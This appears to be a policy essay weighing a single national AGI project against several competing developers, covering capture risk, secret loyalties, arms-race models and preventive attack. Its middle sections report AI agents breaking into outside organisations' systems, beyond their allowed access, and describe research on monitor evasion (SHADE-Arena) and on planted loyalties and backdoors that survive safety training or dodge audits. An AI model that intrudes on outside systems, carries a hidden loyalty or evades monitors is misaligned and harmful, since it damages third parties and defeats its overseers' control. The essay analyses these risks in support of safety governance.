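Forethought points out that competition can raise safety standards if customers want safer systems and can tell which ones are safer. Customers can often tell when a chatbot flatters them or invents facts, and OpenAI says it reduced both problems in GPT-5. But they can't see how well a company guards its model weights, or whether a model would behave differently in situations that appear unmonitored. Customer pressure is therefore weakest for the hidden faults that could lead to an AI takeover.

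Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that striving to reach AGI first risks a race to the bottom on safety. This could happen even while competition for customers improves the safety that customers notice. Forethought considers it unclear which effect is stronger overall.

Companies may also publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors, but others can use the results whatever the motive. Around the time of the 2025 exercise, Anthropic was releasing several of its tests for other developers and outside evaluators. One of them, SHADE-Arena, measures whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Bowman and colleagues expect publishing such tests to be easier to scale up than arranging exchanges between companies.

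Competitors have also written safety papers together. In 2025, researchers from several laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published one arguing that reading a model's reasoning is an effective but fragile way to detect scheming. If one of those companies later trained its models in a way that made their reasoning harder to read, it would be ignoring a warning its own researchers had helped write.

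Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that companies still keep much of their work on alignment tests private or publish it late. A government project would have less commercial reason to hide its results, but it would also have less reason to publish them to win trust, and secrecy rules might prevent it from publishing them.

Rival developers also give dissenters somewhere else to work. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligence, resigned and said publicly that safety had taken second place to new products. He joined Anthropic the same month. With only one project, he would have had to keep quiet or give up working on frontier models.

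This is less useful to someone who objects to the whole industry. Jacob Coxon, another former OpenAI employee, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused all the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the probability above 10 per cent within the next decade, La Tercera reports. Coxon could speak openly about his reasons for leaving, unlike Joseph Rotblat, who agreed to hide his when he left the Manhattan Project. But Coxon was free to do so mainly because he worked for a private company, and he might have been just as free if Anthropic had had no rivals.

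### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

No rival developer discovered the most serious known AI incident of 2026. Someone broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July, and the company disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were the likely source, and later paused some of its training. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research then investigated and published their findings on 26 August.

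Hugging Face noticed the attack because it was the victim, with records of the intrusion and a reason to examine them. But OpenAI had the records that could show where the attack came from. If the agents had misbehaved only inside OpenAI's network, no victim would have reported anything, and the public would have depended on OpenAI to notice and disclose the problem.

A merger wouldn't remove this check entirely, since a single project's agents could also attack outsiders, who might notice. But Hugging Face was free to publish what it found. A government agency or military contractor in the same position might have to keep quiet, especially if the project was secret.

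Ten days after OpenAI identified its agents, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests dating back to April. METR later investigated that case too, according to Tom's Guide. The timing suggests that one developer's accident can prompt another to check its own records for similar ones, though Anthropic might have found these anyway. METR could also apply what it had learned at one company to the other.

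### A second weapons laboratory

A government can keep some rivalry inside a monopoly. Until 1952, Los Alamos was the only American laboratory that designed nuclear weapons. Edward Teller, who thought it was working too slowly on the hydrogen bomb, campaigned with the physicist Ernest Lawrence for a second laboratory. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed it. The commission gave in after the Air Force showed interest in sponsoring its own laboratory, and Livermore opened that September. The government paid for both laboratories, and the University of California managed both for more than 50 years.

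At first, Livermore and Los Alamos competed mainly on performance. Livermore's first two tests failed in 1953, as did its Koon test in 1954. It then won the job of designing a warhead for the Navy's Polaris missile by promising more than Los Alamos thought was realistic. The missile entered service with that warhead in 1960. Two AI teams in one project could compete in the same way, by promising their sponsor more capable models.

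The nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore had more need to check each other's work after the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, because test explosions could no longer reveal mistakes. In 1995 a government task force recommended gradually moving most of Livermore's weapons work to Los Alamos. The Clinton administration kept both laboratories, partly so that each could review the other's judgements. The same reasoning applies to an AGI project, which couldn't rely on full tests either.

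Most of what these reviews find is classified. One public result came in 2006, when scientists at the two laboratories concluded that the plutonium cores of most warheads would last at least 85 years, up from earlier estimates of 45 to 60. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, reviewed the work and thought most would last more than a century, which weakened the case for building a large new factory to make replacements. It is hard to tell how much credit belongs to having two laboratories and how much to JASON. Livermore scientists also rechecked the atmospheric ignition question and the lithium explanation for Castle Bravo, but only decades after the tests.

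The rivalry was expensive. Livermore alone now employs more than 8,000 people, and it duplicates some of the expertise and equipment at Los Alamos. The rivalry also caused resentment. In 1954 a popular book credited Livermore with the hydrogen bomb, although Los Alamos had designed the devices used in the Mike and Bravo tests. The director of Los Alamos had to correct the story publicly. Each laboratory also had a reason to keep proposing new weapons. Herbert York, Livermore's first director, later argued that the enthusiasm of American weapons designers and other technologists had helped drive the arms race.

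The sponsor can change what the laboratories compete for. In 2007 the government chose between their designs for a new warhead that would have to enter service without a nuclear test. It picked Livermore's, largely because that design was closer to ones already tested, though Congress later refused to fund it. An AGI project could similarly give more computing power to the team with the stronger safety case, or reward each team for finding faults in the other's models. But it would then have to protect two sets of researchers, and probably two sets of model weights, from spies. A president could also close the second laboratory much more easily than a rival company, so the laboratory's staff might hesitate to embarrass the project.

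### Could independent evaluators replace rivals?

A developer may have reasons to exaggerate a fault in a competitor's model or to ignore it. Making the model look dangerous can win customers, but if the developer's own model has the same fault, accusing the competitor can prompt people to check both. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged results before publishing them. This reduced the risk of misunderstandings. It also gave each company a chance to ask for gentler wording, though there is no sign that either did.

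Rivals can also miss the same things. Anthropic used versions of Claude to talk to OpenAI's models and to score most of the conversations. The scoring model usually had no information about which company's model it was scoring. This limited favouritism, but the scoring could still have missed any behaviour that Claude treats as normal.

Evaluators such as METR don't sell competing models, so they have less reason to flatter or disparage a developer. They can also run the same tests on every company. OpenAI said after the 2025 exercise that the American and British governments' AI testing institutes were particularly valuable for standardising evaluations. Embedded evaluators can see models during training, which neither the 2025 exercise nor the proposed 2026 deal allowed a rival to do. Tom's Guide points out that companies grant this access voluntarily and largely control what the evaluators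 see and publish. A law creating a single project could remove that weakness by giving evaluators the right to see models and publish their findings.

Evaluators could therefore survive a merger, but their work would be harder. They would have no other American frontier model for comparison, and no second developer to work with if the project shut them out. They would also lose the use of competitors' models as testing tools. For its main tests in 2025, Anthropic used a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to help with any request, including requests to play a criminal or design a trap for another model. An evaluator of a single project might have to choose between a weaker foreign model and the project's own, which could share the faults it was supposed to find. A second laboratory inside the project could supply a more independent model, if it had trained its models separately.

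## What happens if the single project is captured

A single project's director, a few of its senior staff, or the president it answers to could capture it and use it for private ends. Rival developers check each other's leaders as well as each other's models. Suppose five companies each have a fifth of the country's frontier computing power. If someone captures one of them, the other four together still have four times as much computing power as the captured company. If all of that computing power belonged to a single project, whoever captured the project would control all of it.

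This danger is the main reason Hadshar and Davidson tentatively oppose consolidation. The project would have more resources than any one company and no rival with comparable systems, and outsiders would probably get weaker AI. Competing companies have a strong incentive to sell better systems to more people at lower prices, while a monopoly could hold back its best systems without losing customers. Courts, newspapers, opposition parties and other businesses would then have to deal with the project using weaker AI than its own. In the comments on Forethought's post, one reader objected that people can wait a few more years for the benefits of AI. The reply was that even a short period of very unequal power makes totalitarian rule more likely.

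The project and the government would also become less independent of each other. A president has limited attention and can be much more closely involved with one project than with five. The project would gain access to the state's other resources. Officials who might have investigated a private company would hesitate to investigate the government's own flagship programme.

Hadshar and Davidson mention one exception. Consolidation would leave power less concentrated globally if it slowed American development enough for China to keep up, where several faster developers would have let the United States dominate the world. They give this scenario little weight because it depends on so many conditions.

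### Replacing people who could refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which advanced AI could help one person or a very small group seize power in an established democracy. One is by replacing the people whose cooperation a coup has always needed. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers carried out their orders slowly or half-heartedly, and within hours enough lawmakers had got inside to vote the decree down. AI systems trained to obey the president would have carried out the same orders without reluctance.

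The staff of an AI developer can restrain or rescue its leaders by threatening to leave. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was back in less than a week after nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. They could have used the same threat against him. They had this power because the company couldn't operate without them and another company was ready to hire them. Automation would remove the first condition, and consolidating AI development into a single project would remove the second. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* adds that an automated firm may be easier for outsiders to seize, since they wouldn't need employees to keep it running.

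A second project would help if the government bought AI for its armed forces and agencies from both, because a captor would need both developers' systems to obey. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend several independent suppliers for critical systems partly for this reason. But the number of suppliers matters much less if a president is seizing power and both developers have built their systems to follow the president's orders. A law requiring military AI to refuse illegal orders would protect better in that case, and a single project could also build systems that do this.

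### Models with a hidden loyalty

A project's leaders could also build AI systems that appear to serve everyone but secretly serve the leaders. Hadshar and Davidson define secret loyalties as undetected biases towards the interests of an AI system's developers or some other small group. The bias could be slight, such as advice that tends to favour that group, or much more dangerous. In an example from *AI-Enabled Coups*, military robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a loyalty in one generation could spread to the next.

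With a single project, every agency and company in the country would rely on models from the same source. Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that hidden behaviour planted in a model can survive later safety training, so a company that adapted the project's model might unknowingly pass on a hidden loyalty to whoever had captured the project. A second developer that did its own pre-training could supply systems without that loyalty, unless its leaders were also involved. The second developer would also employ people who know how such tampering works.

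Rivals may be better at supplying clean models than at detecting compromised ones. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that testers who could only query small test models mostly missed a planted loyalty, while inspecting the training data revealed it. Competitors can usually only query each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their 2025 tests. One embedded evaluator who can read a project's training data might therefore catch more than four rival companies that can't. Hadshar and Davidson also concede that fierce competition could make a loyalty easier to install, because a chief executive could justify skipping the checks that would reveal it by citing the need for speed.

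### Keeping the best systems for a few people

If only the project's leaders could use its most capable systems, they might not need to give those systems a hidden loyalty. They could use them to break into computer networks, design weapons, plan strategy and persuade people, gradually gaining enough power to stage a coup. Many of the early steps might be legal. A director with private access to an AI that is better at strategy than any human could win budget fights, outmanoeuvre critics and choose the next members of the oversight board without breaking any rules.

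Competition obstructs this route more directly than the others. A developer that withheld its best system would lose business to one that didn't, and the captor's opponents could buy something comparable to defend themselves. But this protection depends on how close the rival is. If the second developer is three months behind, the leader has exclusive access for about three months, which could be enough if AI is improving itself quickly by then. Companies may also keep their best models internal for months despite competition, as Kokotajlo expects.

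### Rules a powerful project could break

A government could try to reproduce the effects of competition through a single project's charter, which could require the project to sell access, publish its risk assessments and stay out of politics. Hadshar and Davidson's central objection is that such checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and therefore easier to reverse. They ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it became hugely powerful, and say they haven't seen a plan that answers this well enough.

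A company that hides its best product from customers loses money even if nobody finds out why. But a monopoly project that breaks its charter is penalized only if an inspector notices, a court or Congress acts, and somebody carries out the decision. All of these people would grow weaker relative to the project as its systems improved.

Competition also depends on policy, including antitrust law and a government that leaves companies alone. A president could use the Defense Production Act to cut all but one of them off from the computing capacity they need. But that would be a public act against several rich companies with lawyers, customers and shareholders, while weakening an inspection rule inside a classified programme would attract much less attention. A government could therefore remove either safeguard, but competition would be harder to remove, probably much harder.

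Unchecked power could also corrupt a project run by people with good intentions. *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) compares a dominant AGI project to the ring in Tolkien's novels, which gives its owner enormous power and corrupts anyone who tries to use it for good. Cotton-Barratt attributes this corruption to the loss of social pressure, not to anything evil in the technology. Other people normally keep us decent by rewarding good behaviour and punishing bad behaviour, which gradually shapes what we want, but someone with enough power no longer needs their approval. Subordinates stop bringing bad news, and people who are willing to behave unethically to get power are more likely to end up with it. Keeping control would also preserve the project's options, so it would always have a reason to delay sharing power, even if sharing would be better for everyone.

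Cotton-Barratt also objects to a project having the power to take over the world, even if it never did anything harmful, because everyone else would live at its mercy. Having several projects would ease his concern. They would compete to sell their services, which would give the rest of the world enough bargaining power to demand evidence that the models had no secret loyalties. They could also punish any project among them that behaved badly. But he worries that a few projects might collude instead.

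He calls the post deliberately one-sided, and it explains how leaders might go wrong better than it estimates how likely they are to do so. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *AI centralization and the One Ring*, replied that the distribution of power is only one consideration among many, and that it is more useful to ask how to design institutions that stay committed to the common good. Another argued that OpenAI had acted inconsistently with its own charter and that other centres of power hadn't stopped it. The second objection is more damaging, because having several companies doesn't help much if none of them has a reason to confront the one that misbehaves.

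### Could several companies be worse?

Competition among a few firms still leaves power far from broadly distributed. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, complains that a handful of private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier. Hadshar and Davidson accept that consolidation would matter less if power would become very concentrated anyway. But even if five firms all refuse to sell their best models to outsiders, none of them can easily strip the others of power.

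More companies also means more leaders who might try to seize power. Suppose each project's leaders independently have a 5 per cent chance of trying. With five projects, the chance of at least one attempt is then 23 per cent. If an attempt from inside a single project always succeeded, five projects would be safer only if the other companies and the government could defeat an attempt at least 78 per cent of the time. They may be able to do so while the government is far stronger than any company, but this is less realistic once a company's AI could defeat the government's. The calculation doesn't apply to a coup by the president, because there is only one president however many developers there are.

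One company might also pull so far ahead that competition ends, even though nobody planned a single project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first AGI project became so powerful that it was in effect a world government. By default, a private developer would align its systems to its chief executive or to the company's rules of governance. The chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Even if the rules held, ultimate power would belong to the largest shareholders, who probably represent a small fraction of society. The note points out that corporate governance was not designed for political power and has not been tested at restraining it, while democracy is the best method anyone has tried.

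Public bodies are also subject to laws that don't apply to companies, such as the Bill of Rights, which generally restrains only the government in the United States. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. A public project would have these constraints from the start. According to the note, the government would probably step in anyway if a private company got close to AGI, and the resulting public project would be hasty and involve no other countries.

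The same note, however, ranks a private company as the least likely kind of AGI project to become a world government, because the company's government starts with far more force, can monitor the company and can take it over. A government-led project has no such authority above it. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* similarly warns that a government that forces its way into AI development might itself become the centre of concentrated influence.

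Legal limits on a public project are therefore most reliable against its director and least reliable against the president, who commands the people responsible for enforcing the law. The dismissed inspectors general didn't get their jobs back even after a court ruled in their favour. But a government that couldn't control one project might do no better with five. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that good versions of both arrangements depend on the same government doing its job well, so a government would probably be good at both running a single project and regulating a market, or bad at both.

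### A project that only trains and tests

If a single project is going to happen anyway, its designers could try to limit its power. In Hadshar and Davidson's narrow variant, the project would do only pre-training and safety testing, and private companies would adapt and sell its models. Those companies would help enforce this limit because they would have money and customers at stake. They would quickly notice and complain if the project stopped supplying models or began selling to their customers.

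Inspectors would be less likely to notice if the project adapted models for its own private use. The project would have the chips and staff, and a legitimate reason to adapt models, since testers often need to train a model further to find out what dangerous things it can do. Inspectors would have to distinguish models adapted for safety tests from those adapted to serve the director. Putting the testing in a separate organisation with its own computers and management could make this easier.

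The project would also decide which companies receive its models. It could favour those that stay friendly and delay deliveries to those that complain, which would weaken the only people with a commercial reason to enforce the limit. Cotton-Barratt recognises this problem and hopes for great care in treating the companies equally. A law could require the project to give every licensed company the same model at the same moment. The companies could then compare what they received, which would make favouritism hard to hide.

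### Bans on lobbying and media ownership

Hadshar and Davidson suggest restricting the project's rights to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies and lobby politicians. These restrictions are fairly easy to police at first, because payments leave records and no one can secretly own a television station for long. American law already limits how federal agencies may use public money to lobby Congress or spread propaganda. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had broken these limits while promoting a water rule on social media. The EPA disputed the finding, and the GAO has no power to punish anyone.

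An AGI project might not need to buy influence in any of these ways. If officials, journalists and voters all took advice from its models, a slight bias in the answers could affect politics more than an advertising campaign, and there would be no payment to detect. The ban would also not stop a project that used cyberattacks or force. The ban is still worth having as an early warning, because a breach would reveal the political ambitions of the project's leaders while others could still stop them. It would be much less useful against a project that was already very powerful.

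### Sharing models that are almost as good

Hadshar and Davidson propose two sharing rules to stop a leading company from pulling too far ahead of its competitors, and a government could apply both to a single project. The first would require the project to offer cheap online access to models close to its best, with the weights staying on its own computers. The second would require it to sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model.

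Some of these rules would constrain a project that had decided to break them much more than others would. The project could cut off online access to its models in minutes, but it couldn't take back weights that companies were already running on their own machines. Every past sale would therefore continue to limit its advantage, even if it refused to make another. Buyers with enough chips could also train the models further and become rivals again. Weight-sharing is therefore the most robust of these designs, but mainly because it partly undoes the consolidation.

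Writing the rule in terms of compute also keeps the gap in effective compute from widening when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, buyers would be about a year behind the project. If growth sped up to a hundredfold a year, they would be only six months behind. Under a rule that released each model after a year, the same acceleration would widen the gap in effective compute from tenfold to a hundredfold. Either rule would fail if the project hid its best model, so inspectors would need their own record of how it used its chips.

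Sharing weights weakens security. Chinese intelligence could try to steal a model about a year behind the American frontier, but it would be of little use if China is already only six or seven months behind. A criminal or terrorist group would gain much more from it. The weight-sharing rule therefore makes the most sense if capture is a greater danger than the spread of powerful models to small groups.

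### Splitting control of key decisions

A project could also require several people or institutions to agree before anyone changes its models' instructions, gives the models access to weapons or starts a very large training run. This would not be an effective check on a director who appoints all of them. Cotton-Barratt considers it especially important that nobody can gain too much control over who else holds power.

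Forethought's *AGI and World Government* proposes dividing control among a coalition of democratic countries, so that the others could resist if one of them became authoritarian. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, because if votes followed population, a country could seize control by rapidly adding citizens, possibly including digital ones. The arrangement would be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years, because people should be able to design something better with AGI's help. However, a powerful project might refuse to renegotiate.

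A vote protects a partner only if the partner can withhold something when the others ignore the vote. Locking the weights so that opening them takes keys from several countries might help, but the computers have to unlock the weights to run the model, and the country with the data centres could try to copy them then. Hosting some of the data centres abroad would give partners more physical control, but it would also mean more sites to guard. The Netherlands makes the machines that the most advanced chip factories need, and Taiwan makes most of the chips, so either could restrict supplies to a project that broke its agreements.

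This leverage would take effect slowly, because the project could keep using chips it already had. It would also disappear if the United States built a complete supply chain of its own. Forethought notes that countries outside a project can threaten to restrict chipmaking components, or threaten war, to get access to the weights and preserve a balance of power. If every important supplier joined the coalition, members could restrain each other more effectively, but the countries left outside would have little except force to bargain with.

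## How rival states might respond to a national project

Merging American AGI companies into one project would end the race between them but not the race with China. This is a concern because, in Polborn's model, two rivals can each take more risks than ten would. Governments also have options that companies lack. A state that expects to lose the race might sabotage the leader's project or go to war to stop it.

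### RAND's two-country model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose how to develop AGI without knowing what the other will choose. Each can follow a baseline strategy, which puts more effort into reducing risk, or an accelerated strategy, which is faster and more dangerous. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff A, and the other receives B by adopting the technology later. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. Whenever either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

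Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − x, whatever its rival does, and that increase is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If the rival is accelerating, the danger already exists, so accelerating is always the better choice. If the rival is being careful, accelerating is better only when this gain is larger than c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, which makes the gain 20. A country's expected payoffs are then:

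| Its own choice | Rival careful, c = 10 | Rival accelerates, c = 10 | Rival careful, c = 30 | Rival accelerates, c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Accelerated | 70 | 50 | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60 each by being careful. When c is 30, they face a coordination problem. If both are careful, neither gains by accelerating, so cooperation can hold. But if both are accelerating, neither gains by slowing down alone. The outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

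A country should be careful if it thinks its rival's probability of being careful is greater than the gain from accelerating divided by c. With a gain of 20, the threshold of trust needed for cooperation is 67 per cent when c is 30, but only 20 per cent when c is 100.

Abraham and her co-authors also consider a version in which the countries choose again in each round, earning something from ordinary AI progress, until one of them builds AGI. Each can promise to be careful for as long as the other is, and to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. If AGI is unlikely in any one round, this can work as long as the two countries earn more by being careful together than by racing together. As AGI becomes more likely, they have less to lose if cooperation breaks down and more to gain by suddenly accelerating. An agreement may therefore be easiest to sustain while AGI still looks distant, when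 governments have the least reason to negotiate one. Each country must also be able to detect cheating.

Because the model treats each country as a single decision-maker, it can't directly compare a national project with several companies, but it does show how a project could change the other country's incentives. If China expected an American AGI to leave it with nothing, B would fall from 20 to zero and the gain from accelerating would rise to 25. With c at 30, China would need to be 83 per cent confident of American restraint, up from 67. If a believable promise to share the benefits raised B to 60, the required confidence would fall to 33 per cent.

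Abraham and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. An important one is the assumption that both governments see the same risks and rewards. If China put c at 10 while the United States put it at 30, China would accelerate regardless, and the United States would have to follow if it knew this.

### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational governments fight, since war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers is the commitment problem. Two states may both prefer a deal to a war but fail to reach one because the state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep the deal once it has more power.

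Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. The weaker one can get 40 today, because that is roughly what it could win by fighting. Once its rival has AGI, the weaker state will get only 10. The rival could promise to let it keep 40, but would have no reason to honour that promise after building AGI. The weaker state therefore expects to lose 30 by waiting. If it would lose less than 30 by fighting now, it does better by attacking.

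The benefit of attacking an AI project is less certain than this suggests, because the project might never produce a decisive system and the attack might fail. If the attacker thinks the project has a 50 per cent chance of producing a decisive AGI and an attack has a 50 per cent chance of preventing it, the attack prevents an expected loss of 7.5 rather than 30. An attack that only delayed the project would be worth even less. If the target has nuclear weapons, even a small chance of nuclear retaliation could outweigh the expected benefit.

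Burdette and Demelash find in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a preventive attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will be very powerful. To win funding, supporters of a national project might tell Congress that the first country to build AGI will dominate all the others, but this would also be the best argument in Beijing for stopping the project.

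A state might sabotage a rival's project because it fears domination. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that it might also do so because it expects the rival to build a misaligned system. A promise to share power would not address this second fear. The project would have to show foreign experts that its system was safe, and nobody yet knows how to do this convincingly for a superintelligence.

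### What a national project would change

Foreign governments might read a merger as a statement of intent, because a government programme with a mandate to reach AGI first is harder to see as ordinary commerce than a company's race for customers. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because American AI companies already have contracts with the Pentagon. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes several corporate efforts to build superintelligence as "AI Manhattan Projects" already under way.

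A merger would also make one successful attack more valuable. Because the leading American companies are close in capability, destroying the leader's data centres would set American AI back by only a few months. If one project had most of the country's frontier chips and researchers, a successful attack might gain the attacker years. The project could reduce this risk by spreading its chips over several sites, but this would make it somewhat less secure. Katzke and Futerman (2024) warn in *The Manhattan Trap* that the centralisation needed for extreme security would leave a country's AI programme more exposed to a single military attack.

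Good security could also make an attack more likely by closing off theft, which is China's easiest way to keep up with American research without fighting. A project isolated from the internet would also be harder to sabotage with a cyberattack, leaving physical force as one of the few remaining options. Hendrycks and his co-authors would protect model weights from terrorists and disloyal insiders but stop short of security that could keep out a superpower. They argue that trying to shut China out would raise the risk of escalation and drive away the many Chinese researchers at American companies.

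Secrecy would make a national project's promises of restraint harder for rival states to believe. Companies sell their models, publish some of their research and lose staff to competitors, so foreign governments can follow roughly what they are doing. A classified project could keep to an agreed limit and still be unable to prove it.

A merger would help in one respect, because a single project would be easier to halt and inspect. That would make the United States a more reliable partner in an agreement, provided it let foreign inspectors in. A law binding several companies could achieve much the same.

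### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to prevent each other from gaining a monopoly on superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable its project before it is finished.

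Rival states would start with espionage. They could then use hackers or insiders to corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, and this sabotage would be hard to tell from the ordinary faults of a large training run. If that wasn't enough, they could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, bomb the data centre, or threaten something unrelated to AI. The paper doubts that building underground would protect a project. It estimates that this would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and that spies and saboteurs could still get in.

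They think this deterrent exists by default but needs maintenance. In their view, states should make clear in advance what they would attack and how, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. States should also allow inspections that can distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. They want the standoff to buy time for better verification, not to last for decades.

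"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues strongly against an American Manhattan Project for AGI. It says that satellites would easily detect the project, that China would not wait to see whether it succeeded, and that the typical outcome would be extreme escalation. If this is right, merging AI developers into one national project to secure a long lead could provoke an attack that destroys that lead.

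Critics doubt that the threat would work. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised objections in an early response to the proposal, and one of the three restates them in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that intelligence about a rival's progress probably wouldn't be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

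Other critics have focused on how MAIM would differ from nuclear deterrence. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that it would need clearer and earlier red lines, because by the time AI systems are visibly improving themselves, it could be too late to respond. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that a government usually knows when a nuclear missile has hit it, but may not know that a foreign laboratory is a few months from superintelligence. They add that sabotage might only delay a project, whereas a nuclear attack could destroy a country.

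The objections apply much more strongly to bombing than to covert sabotage. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, shows that a state can harm a closely guarded programme without starting a war. But Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching. Secret sabotage is also a poor deterrent, because a threat can only deter a state that knows about it. States may therefore often sabotage each other's projects without persuading anyone to stop.

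If the critics are right, a national project is more likely to survive, which helps the case for one, but fear of sabotage would do little to slow either country. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI infrastructure more resilient and prepare to counter hostile military uses of AI, a policy that doesn't depend on winning the race or slowing it. A country with several independent developers might find this policy easier to carry out, since losing one developer would not stop the country's AI work.

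### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

According to Katzke and Futerman, supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, including a way to neutralise other countries' nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these assumptions are correct, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it.

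The project could avoid this danger in only three situations. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have little reason to race them. The project might stay hidden, but its data centres, power use and supply chain would be very hard to conceal. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

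Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other did. This is essentially the second case in RAND's model. Their illustrative payoffs give each country 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one cooperates, their table gives the cooperating country 2 and the racing country 0, but their explanation requires the reverse. With those two figures switched, a country should cooperate if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will. Verification could therefore be far from perfect and still make cooperation worthwhile. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also use a formal model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

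The weak point in the case for restraint is that it depends on how large leaders believe the danger is. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States could build superintelligence with a 10 per cent risk of losing control, while waiting would carry a 20 per cent risk that China builds it first. If American leaders consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. To change their minds, verification would have to reduce the risk of China building it first to below 10 per cent. Leaders who think the risk of losing control is 1 per cent would need much stronger assurance that China would wait too.

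The argument also has less force if AGI shifts power gradually, as electricity did. A rival would then have more time to catch up and less reason to attack, but coming first would also bring a smaller advantage. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon himself doubts that AI would end nuclear deterrence, because countermeasures could defeat many of the ways it might find or intercept an opponent's missiles. If nuclear weapons would still protect the country that loses the race, racing and preventive war both make less sense.

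### Osirak and the Chinese bomb

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would produce plutonium for Iraqi bombs. Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not retaliate militarily, but it began a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium. The political scientist Dan Reiter says this effort grew from about 400 scientists to 7,000. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who has studied Iraq's nuclear programme, argues that it lacked direction before the attack and that the attack made Iraq's leaders more determined to get a bomb. Inspectors uncovered the full effort only after the 1991 Gulf War.

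The United States considered a similar attack on China. In July 1963, President Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would help stop China's bomb programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, then concluded that a Chinese bomb would do little to change the military balance and that the benefits of an attack would not justify its risks. On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

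An attack on China's early nuclear program might well have missed the most important site. American analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium and suspected that a plant at Baotou was producing it. The bomb actually used enriched uranium from Lanzhou, where the analysts thought production had not yet begun. Judging how close a laboratory is to superintelligence would probably be harder than assessing Baotou, a large industrial site that satellites could photograph.

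Neither case is much like an attack on an American or Chinese AI project. Neither Iraq in 1981 nor China in 1963 had nuclear weapons, so both were much safer targets than the United States or China would be now. This suggests that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely. But American officials held back from attacking China in 1964 partly because they expected to lose little by waiting. A government that expected a rival's AGI to give it permanent control would expect to lose far more by waiting.

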